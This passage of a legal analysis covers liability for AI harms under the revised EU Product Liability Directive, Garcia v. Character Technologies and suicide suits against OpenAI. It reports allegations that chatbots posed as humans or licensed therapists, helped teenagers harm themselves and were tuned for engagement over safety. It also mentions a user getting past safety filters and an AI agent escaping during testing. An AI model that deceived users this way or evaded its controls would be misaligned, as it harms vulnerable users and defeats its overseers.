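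A university that publishes the weights of a research model should therefore be exempt. The position of a large company that gives away its weights is less clear. The company could point out that it charges nothing and uses an ordinary repository. A claimant could answer that the company publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services, and that recital 26 treats even a giveaway in a sponsoring campaign as commercial. The exemption may also not apply if the licence forbids certain uses or bars large competitors, because users are then not free to use and modify the model as recital 14 requires.

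If a manufacturer builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the model's defects and the original supplier is not (recital 15). This rule lets people injured by a faulty medical device containing such a model claim against the device's manufacturer, but it does not help victims when criminals download an exempt model and use it directly, because merely using a model does not make anyone liable under the directive. Those victims could sue the criminals only under other national law.

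Even without the exemption, publishing weights reduces a developer's exposure to liability. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls the model for as long as it offers access, and remains responsible for safety updates. If it has published the weights, it can offer a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and recital 51 excludes liability for updates that an owner chose not to install. Ramakrishnan feared that strict liability would give developers an incentive to publish weights, and these rules strengthen that incentive.

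### When an AI system is defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The first criterion resembles the American consumer-expectations test but uses the expectations of the public at large (recital 30), so a bystander can rely on it more easily than on the American test.

Under Article 7(2), courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, the safety rules that apply to it and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

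Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after release if the defect came from software within its control. For example, an AI system that recommends insulin doses and keeps learning from patients' records could be safe when a hospital starts using it, but six months later begin to recommend dangerous doses for very thin patients. The manufacturer could not use the defence because it can still send updates, which keeps the software within its control. Recital 32 adds that a company cannot escape liability for harmful behaviour by calling it unexpected if the system's design allowed unexpected behaviour to develop.

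A manufacturer can also be liable for an update that makes a safe system dangerous, or for failing to supply an update that was necessary for safety and that it was able to supply. The directive imposes no general duty to provide updates (Recital 51), so the manufacturer may stop, but it must then compensate people whom the unrepaired defect injures.

Developers often replace a model with a safer one within months. Under Article 7(3), the better model does not by itself prove that the older one was defective, but a claimant can still use it as evidence of what safety was possible. Warnings give developers limited protection, because a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect (recital 31). A notice that a chatbot may make mistakes would not excuse its developer if the chatbot gave a child instructions for self-harm.

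### Evidence and presumptions

Once a claimant has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 entitles her to relevant evidence the defendant holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must be able to protect trade secrets. It can require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form, and under recital 42 disclosure includes documents the defendant has to create by compiling information it already has. Unlike the rule in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, Article 9 is not limited to high-risk systems, so it applies to general-purpose models. Frattone's objection that a plausibility test may overwhelm claimants applies to Article 9 too.

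A court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant does not disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. This includes failing to keep logs that the law requires (recital 46).
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary circumstances or during reasonably foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

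If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

Article 10(4) is the most important rule for AI. If a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, she need only show that the product is likely to be defective or that the defect is a likely cause of the damage. The court must then presume whichever of the two she could not prove. Recital 48 names machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty. The insulin patient would not have to explain how the system works or why its design makes her claim hard to prove. She could show that the recommended doses rose over several months without medical reason, and that patients like her fell ill after receiving them.

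The defendant can rebut each presumption. In the insulin case, it might use logs to show that a nurse had entered the wrong weight. The directive does not define "likely", but Recital 48 contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require. A claimant should therefore be able to succeed with weaker evidence than usual, though courts in different countries may set the level differently.

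### Defects that science could not reveal

Article 11(1) gives a manufacturer several defences, including proof that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This protects a company if someone steals its model before release, and probably if an AI agent escapes during an internal test. A company might put a model into service by using it commercially in the EU before selling it, but a laboratory test outside the EU hardly counts. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents involving AI agents have intensified the European debate over responsibility for harm during testing. Another defence applies if a legal requirement caused the defect.

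The development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) matters more for frontier AI. The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company itself knew. A developer that avoided testing could not use the defence if a test known to other researchers would have revealed the defect. The defence therefore gives companies less incentive to avoid testing than a negligence rule does.

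The defence could still protect a frontier developer whose model behaved in a way nobody had seen before. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), the test concerns the particular product and defect, so the developer would argue that general warnings about unpredictable models had not revealed this defect. The claimant would cite recital 32, under which companies that sell products capable of unexpected behaviour remain liable for it. If general warnings are enough to defeat the defence, it gives frontier developers almost no protection; otherwise, it covers some of the dangers that most worried the scientists.

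A court would probably ask whether any method available at the time could have exposed the defect. The developer has to prove that none could, which is difficult if users find the problem within weeks through ordinary experimentation. Proving it would be easier if the behaviour appeared only after thousands of copies of a model had interacted.

Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control. A developer could read this as letting it choose the earlier date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a company running its own model must keep up with new research until it withdraws the model. The second reading fits better with the rule on missing safety updates.

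Article 18 lets member states keep existing national rules that exclude the development-risk defence, provided that they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also adopt new exclusions for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest, but they must notify the Commission and normally wait six months. Public security and public health are acceptable reasons (recital 59), so a state could try to exclude the defence for powerful general-purpose models. That would bring its law closer to Weil's proposal for strict liability, although claimants would still have to prove a defect.

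### Which losses count

Article 6 limits compensation to particular kinds of damage.

| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Pain, suffering and other non-material loss that follows from covered damage | If national law allows it |
| Private property, or property with mixed private and business use | Yes |
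| Property used only for business | No |
| Private data | Yes |
| Data used even partly for business | No |
| Pure economic loss, discrimination or breach of privacy alone | No |
| The defective product itself | No |

Eversheds Sutherland notes that the directive abolishes the €500 threshold for property claims and the financial caps that the earlier rules allowed. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and recital 56 gives financial ceilings as an example of a prohibited limit. Claimants have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly.

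A third party's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage (Article 13). Recital 55 gives the example of a hacker who exploits a product's security weakness. A court can reduce compensation only if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was also at fault.

### The families, the hospital and the power company

Suppose the developer released its model in the EU after 8 December 2026 and ran it on its own servers, and the extortionists attacked a hospital and a power network in a country that had transposed the directive.

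The families of the 60 dead can sue, because Article 5 covers people who succeed to a victim's claim, and relatives can also claim for their own losses where national law allows. Their main difficulty is proving that the model was defective. The developer would argue that extortion falls outside recital 46, which describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and that a kitchen knife is not defective just because somebody can stab a person with it.

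The families could reply that courts must consider all the circumstances, and that the developer's tests had shown what criminals might do with the model. The developer had added safeguards for that reason, and the public may be entitled to expect them to work. Recital 55 gives the families some support, since it holds a manufacturer responsible when a criminal exploits a weakness in its product. However, the recital's example is a hacker who attacks the product and injures the people who rely on it, whereas the extortionists used the model to attack other people.

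The result may depend on what the model did. If it broke into the hospital's network by itself, the software's behaviour directly caused the harm, and the families would have a good case. If it only explained to the gang how to break in, the developer could also argue that its answers were information and so not a product.

Proving that the developer breached the AI Act's duties to reduce systemic risks from general-purpose models could help the families more than relying on the general test. If a court regarded those duties as mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent such attacks, proof of a breach would create a presumption that the model was defective. The developer would dispute that the duties qualify, because the directive refers to "product safety requirements" without naming the AI Act's rules on these models.

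The families are much better off on evidence. They could obtain the developer's tests by showing that their claim was plausible. They might also overcome the objection that the gang could have used a rival's model. The presumption in Article 10(4), unlike the one in the withdrawn directive, covers the whole link between the defect and the damage, so the developer would have to prove that the attack would have succeeded anyway. Article 10(3) would help less, because it depends mainly on similar cases, of which there are few.

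If the model was defective, the gang's crime would not reduce the developer's liability. Nor would poor security at the hospital, because the patients were not responsible for the hospital's conduct. The families might also sue whoever supplied the software that the gang broke into. If the directive covered that software and it had a security flaw, the case would match the example in recital 55 exactly, and the families might find it easier to prove that the software was defective.

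The hospital cannot claim for its own losses, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. The directive also excludes damage to business property such as its equipment, loss of professional data such as its patient records, and pure economic loss such as its lost income. The hospital or a health insurer could recover the cost of treating injured patients only if national law transferred the patients' claims to it. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) mentions public health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France that pay consumers' claims and then try to recover the money from manufacturers.

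The power company is in the same position. Its damaged equipment and lost sales fall outside the directive, so it would have to prove negligence under national law without the directive's presumptions. Its customers could claim under the directive if the blackout damaged their homes, for instance by causing pipes to freeze and burst. Each claim might be small, but every member state must now have a procedure for collective actions by consumers.

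Most of the $700 million would therefore fall outside the directive. The developer's liability for the deaths would be uncapped. A large company could probably pay it, but the damages from an attack that killed thousands might exceed its assets. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If the liable companies are insolvent, Article 8(5) permits member states to compensate victims through a fund, preferably without public money, but does not require one.

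### Comparison with the scientists' request

Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to be liable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent, but under the directive a victim does not have to prove that the harm was foreseeable or preventable. A developer might foresee the misuse of its model, install every known safeguard and release it anyway. On the narrower reading of the scientists' wording, it would not be liable, because no available safeguard could have prevented the harm. Under the directive, it would be liable if the model was still less safe than the public could expect. The development-risk defence would not help, because the developer had discovered the danger.

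Foreseeability still affects which uses a court considers when it judges a product's safety, and it returns in a different form in the development-risk defence. A negligence claimant usually has to show that the danger was foreseeable, whereas under this defence the manufacturer has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. Recital 32 reaches much the same result as the scientists' clause on systems whose behaviour developers cannot predict. Both make a company that chooses to release such a system responsible for the consequences.

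In other respects, the directive is narrower than the scientists' proposal, which referred to harms from frontier models generally. It does not cover damage to power stations and hospitals or non-commercial open releases, and it probably does not cover accidents before a model reaches the market. If an attack destroyed infrastructure without killing anyone, a developer could owe far more under ordinary negligence law than under this no-fault rule.

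The scientists also wanted governments to hold developers liable for safety claims that proved false. The directive does not do so directly, but the way a manufacturer presents its product helps determine what safety people can expect. If a developer advertised its model as unable to assist cyberattacks, victims of an attack it assisted would find it easier to prove a defect.

### Transposition by December 2026

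The directive's original text applied the new rules to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive continued to apply only to products from before that date, so a product first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither. In May 2026 the EU corrected Article 2(1) to read "after 8 December 2026". Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, still give the old wording.

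Models released by 8 December remain under the 1985 rules, whose application to software was uncertain. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Replacing the model behind an existing chatbot with a much more capable one would probably do so, but a minor fix probably would not, since recital 58 distinguishes ordinary updates from substantial modifications.

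At least four countries had passed legislation by early December. Germany was the last of these, and its lower house of parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from late summer, lists the other three and several differences between national laws and drafts.

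| Country | Progress | Notable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted in December 2025 | Limits the development-risk defence for medicines |
| Lithuania | Adopted in June 2026 | |
| Croatia | Amended its civil code rules in July 2026 | |
| Germany | Published its act in October 2026 | Keeps the development-risk defence, except for genetic engineering; extends disclosure to third parties |
| Sweden | Bill before parliament in November 2026 | Lower threshold for the presumptions in complex cases |
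| Finland | Draft in late summer | Excludes the development-risk defence; lower threshold for the presumptions |
| Denmark | Draft in late summer | Keeps its fault-based liability for distributors |

Finland's choice matters most for frontier AI, because its draft would make a developer liable even for a defect that no scientist in the world could have discovered. Finland has long excluded the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, and none of the choices that Reed Smith describes is aimed specifically at AI. Reed Smith also doubts whether Finland and Sweden may drop the requirement that a claimant's difficulties be "excessive", since the directive does not expressly allow states to vary it. The courts may have to decide whether they can.

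The German change would help the families in the test scenario. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), courts can order suppliers, service providers and market surveillance authorities to disclose evidence even if they are not being sued, so the families could seek records from the company that hosted the model. An independent expert can examine sensitive material such as training data before the other side sees it. The Bundestag also asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers and a privately financed compensation fund. Either measure could help if a representative had too few assets to pay, but the request is not binding.

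Sweden's government published its bill, *En ny produktansvarslag* (Regeringen, 2026), on 15 October. A parliamentary committee endorsed it in November, with a vote planned for 25 November and a start date of 1 January 2027, three weeks after the EU deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Other countries were further behind. In late summer, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, and France had taken only preliminary steps.

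Delay in transposing the directive matters to victims because, under settled EU case law, a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. In a country that has not transposed it, victims would have to rely on the old national rules. Judges must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to read a new duty of disclosure into them.

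The United Kingdom is outside the directive, except for Northern Ireland, which must implement it under the Windsor Framework, a 2023 agreement between the UK and the EU. In October the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed including software and AI in Britain's strict product liability rules, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

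Italy was one of the loudest opponents of the AI Liability Directive but has since adopted similar rules. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the defendant's liability insurer. If "anyone" includes companies, the hospital and the power company would have procedural help in Italy that they lack under the product rules. Members of the European Parliament remain divided over whether to bring back such common rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

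## Garcia v. Character Technologies and whether a chatbot is a product

EU legislation defines software as a product, but American judges have to decide case by case whether a chatbot is one. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered the question on 21 May 2025 in a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy. She let his mother pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot app Character.AI, and against Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had examined whether her allegations were true.

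### What the complaint alleged

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet. She later dropped Alphabet from the suit. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* lists her lawyers as the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project.

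The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises her account in its order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Another chatbot presented itself as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and left his basketball team. A human therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. Sewell exchanged messages with one of the characters shortly before he died.

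Garcia claimed that the app was defective and that its makers were negligent, failed to warn parents and deceived users. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she also alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when her son expressed suicidal thoughts. The company has said it takes safety seriously, and it has since limited what minors can do on the platform.

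### What a motion to dismiss decides

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they support a plausible legal claim. Conway heard no witnesses and did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. The defendants could have raised the same legal arguments again after the evidence was gathered.

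A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE, a free-speech organisation that criticised the ruling, notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree with it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet litigation, predicted that the decision would encourage more lawsuits but might give claimants "false hope".

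Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for that claim, and Garcia had not been present during the conversations.

### The app's design and the characters' words

Character Technologies argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service. Florida's Supreme Court had adopted the Restatement's rule on defective products, but that rule does not define "product" and gives only physical examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair.

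American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court considered claims that video games, films and internet material had led a consumer to kill people, and held that the ideas they conveyed were not products. Conway contrasted such cases with *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. A Florida trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it expressed. Courts have split over whether social media platforms are products.

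Garcia's complaint contained both kinds of allegation. Some concerned what the characters had written about sex and suicide, and others concerned the app's design. The complaint alleged that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made the characters imitate people by stuttering, appearing to type, and often insisting that they were human.

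The district court held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations had harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

The distinction works well for age checks, which a company can add without changing what its chatbots say. It is harder to apply to human mannerisms, because a character that claims to be human does so in words. Garcia's best answer is that she objected to a habit the company had built into its characters, whatever the conversation was about. Experts cited in Fortune (2026) give her some support, arguing that human-like manners, long conversations and a memory for personal details encourage users to form emotional bonds with chatbots. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also objected to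 a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

Conway's reasoning about causation is more vulnerable. The maker of a violent video game could also have added age checks or filters, so a claimant could describe almost any harm from content as a design failure. Conway did not explain what limits that argument. A later court that found it too broad could confine the ruling to features unrelated to content.

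### How Google and the founders stayed in the case

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway let Garcia pursue two theories against it.

The first theory treated Google as the maker of a component. A component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product that became defective as a result. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model that Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that year to found Character Technologies. Conway held that Google would not be liable merely because the new company used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and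 the cloud computing without which the app could not have existed.

That distinction would protect a developer that only publishes its research, but probably not one that publishes a model's weights, because other companies then run the developer's own model.

The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted the sale of a defective product. This requires substantial help in committing the wrong and actual knowledge of it, not just carelessness about warning signs. Garcia pointed to research by Google's staff on the dangers of its chatbots, which Conway thought could support an inference that Google knew. Conway also distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding the terrorist group ISIS. ISIS had used services open to everybody, while Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies'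 needs.

Safety research therefore became evidence against the company that had paid for it. Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages companies from looking for danger applies even more strongly when liability depends on a company's actual knowledge of the danger.

The founders lived outside Florida, and Garcia conceded that the state's ordinary rules did not give the court jurisdiction over them. She argued instead that the company was merely their alter ego. Her complaint alleged that they had formed it to get around Google's safety procedures, and had left behind "a shell of a company" in August 2024 when Google rehired them under a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Conway gave her 90 days to gather evidence on the alter-ego theory. In August 2025 one founder again asked the court to dismiss certain claims, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The case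 settled before any ruling on whether the founders could be held personally liable.

### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. They argued that a chatbot's users have a right to receive what it writes, so the defendants did not need to show that the chatbot itself has rights.

Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law that discriminated against its male customers. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected. Conway found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech.

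Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about content moderation. When a company writes a rule that removes certain opinions from its platform, the software carries out a person's choice. Barrett asked whether that is still true if the company tells a language model to remove whatever is "hateful" and the model works out what that means. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation, and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that it was speech.

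Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds but left the constitutional question open, although Tech Justice Law Project describes her decision as a rejection of the company's First Amendment argument.

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expects most tort claims, including negligence claims, to fail if the First Amendment applies. The exception would be claims that meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. FIRE adds that courts have for decades used the First Amendment to bar similar suits against other media, and calls Conway's analysis cursory.

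These critics have a good point about the ruling's logic. Conway accepted that users have a right to receive speech and cited Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech", not speakers. She then asked, in effect, whether a human speaker had chosen the message. But if listeners' rights matter, so does the fact that a reader can learn as much from a generated paragraph as from a human-written one. Protecting children is not always a sufficient answer either. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

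Two other answers to the companies' First Amendment defense are better. First, some of Garcia's claims would not punish any idea, because a duty to provide a reporting button applies whatever the characters discuss. Second, the First Amendment gives little protection to a business that misleads its customers, for instance by offering a chatbot that pretends to be a licensed therapist.

Protection is also weaker for speech that helps people commit crimes. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. No careful AI developer would concede that, so the precedent is of limited help to victims of an AI-assisted attack.

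### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is internet companies' usual defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but not the network.

The immunity does not cover information that a company itself provides, and the act counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its developer is probably at least partly responsible for them. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the immunity would not cover text generated by AI, but his remark was not a ruling.

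A developer could reply that its model only rearranges what other people wrote in the training data, or follows a user's instructions. Character Technologies could have added that users invented many of its characters. That argument is unconvincing for most conversations, because the user supplied a name and a description but the model wrote the lines. The defence is stronger when a chatbot copies a passage from a website word for word.

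Conway's order does not mention Section 230. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and the argument that the app was not a product.

### Settlement and bankruptcy

On 7 January 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the same defendants settled four other cases. One was *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (Law360), which another family had filed in September 2025. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause.

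No court therefore decided whether the app was defective, whether its output was speech or whether it had caused a death. Calvert expects causation to be a separate dispute in each case, because many factors influence a suicide.

Character Technologies still faced state lawsuits after the settlements. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* mentions one by Kentucky's attorney general, who accused the company in January of preying on children, and one that Pennsylvania filed in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

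Lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

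By 2 December Character Technologies had chosen two buyers. Smirks and Pangs, a new company, would pay $24.7 million in cash for the app and the business, and Disney would pay $20 million to license some of the technology. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The sales still needed a judge's approval, with a hearing due on 7 December.

The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. The buyers would then not inherit its debts to people its chatbots had harmed, and those people could claim only against whatever the company had left. Disney had already hired 66 of the 86 employees and was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters. The judge let the sale process continue over the objections of state attorneys general, but did not approve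 the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

Conway's decision to keep Google in Garcia's case now matters greatly to anyone still suing. Claimants must compete with other creditors for the bankrupt company's money, but those who can also sue Google have a defendant able to pay.

Claimants still rely on the product theory, including in suits against OpenAI. In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old Californian girl sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot helped her plan her suicide, though she did not attempt it. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* lists among their claims defective design, failure to warn, negligence and breach of California's new law on companion chatbots. Google responded that it has long shown hotline information to people in a mental health crisis. Gemini is Google's own product, so the parents do not need the component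 theory.

### Victims who never used the product

Sewell was a customer, but the patients in the test scenario had no dealings with the developer. Suppose the extortionists attacked a hospital and a power network in Florida, and the judge followed Conway's reasoning.

The families' claims would not fail just because the patients had never dealt with the developer. Florida extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, in a decision Conway cited. For negligence, she relied on a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable "zone of risk", and who can control that risk, owes a duty to the people it threatens. She held that releasing Character.AI to the public was enough to create such a duty if Garcia's allegations were true. The families could make the same argument with better evidence from the developer's own tests. Conway's reasoning, like the scientists'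 clause on unpredictable systems, bases responsibility on the decision to deploy.

As under the EU directive, the product claim would be strongest if the model broke into the networks itself. If it only advised the gang, the developer would cite *Meow Media*, where the victims had also never used the products, and argue that the model's advice consisted of ideas rather than a product. If the model wrote attack code and the gang launched it, the claim would fall between these two in strength, though code that makes a computer do something is easier to call a product than advice to a person.

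In each version, the families would try to base their claim on the safeguards. They would compare the safeguards' failure to stop the gang to an app's failure to check its users' ages, and argue that the attack was possible only because of how the safeguards were designed. On Conway's broad view of causation, this should be enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

After that, the judge's order would give the plaintiffs little help. They would still have to prove that a better design was available and would have prevented the attack, and Garcia settled before she had to prove anything similar.

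They would also need a developer that could pay. The two sales would bring Character Technologies $44.7 million in cash, about 6% of the $700 million lost in the scenario, which doesn't include compensation for the 60 deaths.

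## Lawsuits against OpenAI over suicide and violence

Character Technologies settled Garcia's case and later went bankrupt, so no jury weighed the evidence against it. OpenAI has more money and is contesting similar claims about ChatGPT. Some claimants say the chatbot helped drive a relative to suicide, and others lost relatives to a crime that a ChatGPT user committed. The lawsuits over crimes come closest to the test scenario, because they seek to hold the developer liable for what a criminal did to a stranger. As of early December 2026, no reported ruling had decided whether OpenAI is liable in any of these cases.

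### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025 after seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

The complaint relies on the consumer-expectations test. In a passage quoted by PPC Land, it argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a minor's "trusted confidant" and then help him to harm himself.

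The Raines also claim that OpenAI could see the danger and had the means to stop it. Its moderation system allegedly scanned Adam's messages as he wrote them and flagged 377 for self-harm content. Fortune (2025) reported that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. According to the complaint, OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If true, this would be strong evidence under the risk-utility test, because OpenAI would struggle to call a safeguard impractical when it already used a similar one for another purpose.

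The Raines also allege that Altman moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Their amended complaint adds that OpenAI's instructions to the model ranked keeping users engaged above not encouraging self-harm.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit by a user who survived a suicide attempt, alleges that Altman overruled his safety staff and that the company squeezed months of testing into one week. It also quotes a warning by OpenAI safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Jan Leike, who had just resigned as head of a safety team, posted those words four days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, so they cannot show that the company ignored the warning when it decided to launch.

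OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Carrier Management (2025), OpenAI said in the filing that Adam told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI (2025) also said the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

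Both sides' figures can be true. A chatbot can recommend a helpline and give a harmful answer an hour later, and a message recommending a helpline may itself be one of the 1,275 mentions, so a jury would have to read the transcripts. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle causation, because in California a defendant's conduct need only be a substantial factor in the harm. But American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless an exception applies, such as when the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse. The Raines have to overcome that rule, which does not apply when a user kills somebody else.

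OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to NBC News, as cited in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company said he broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the safety filters.

In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to foresee. This would be hard for OpenAI to prove because its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, which shows that it foresaw such use (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). Evading the filters could still count as Adam's own fault and reduce the damages. Neither argument would help OpenAI against the family of a murder victim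 who had never accepted its terms or used ChatGPT.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others so that one judge could manage them all, and stayed them until that judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of early December there was no public report of a trial date, verdict or settlement.

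### Victims who never used ChatGPT

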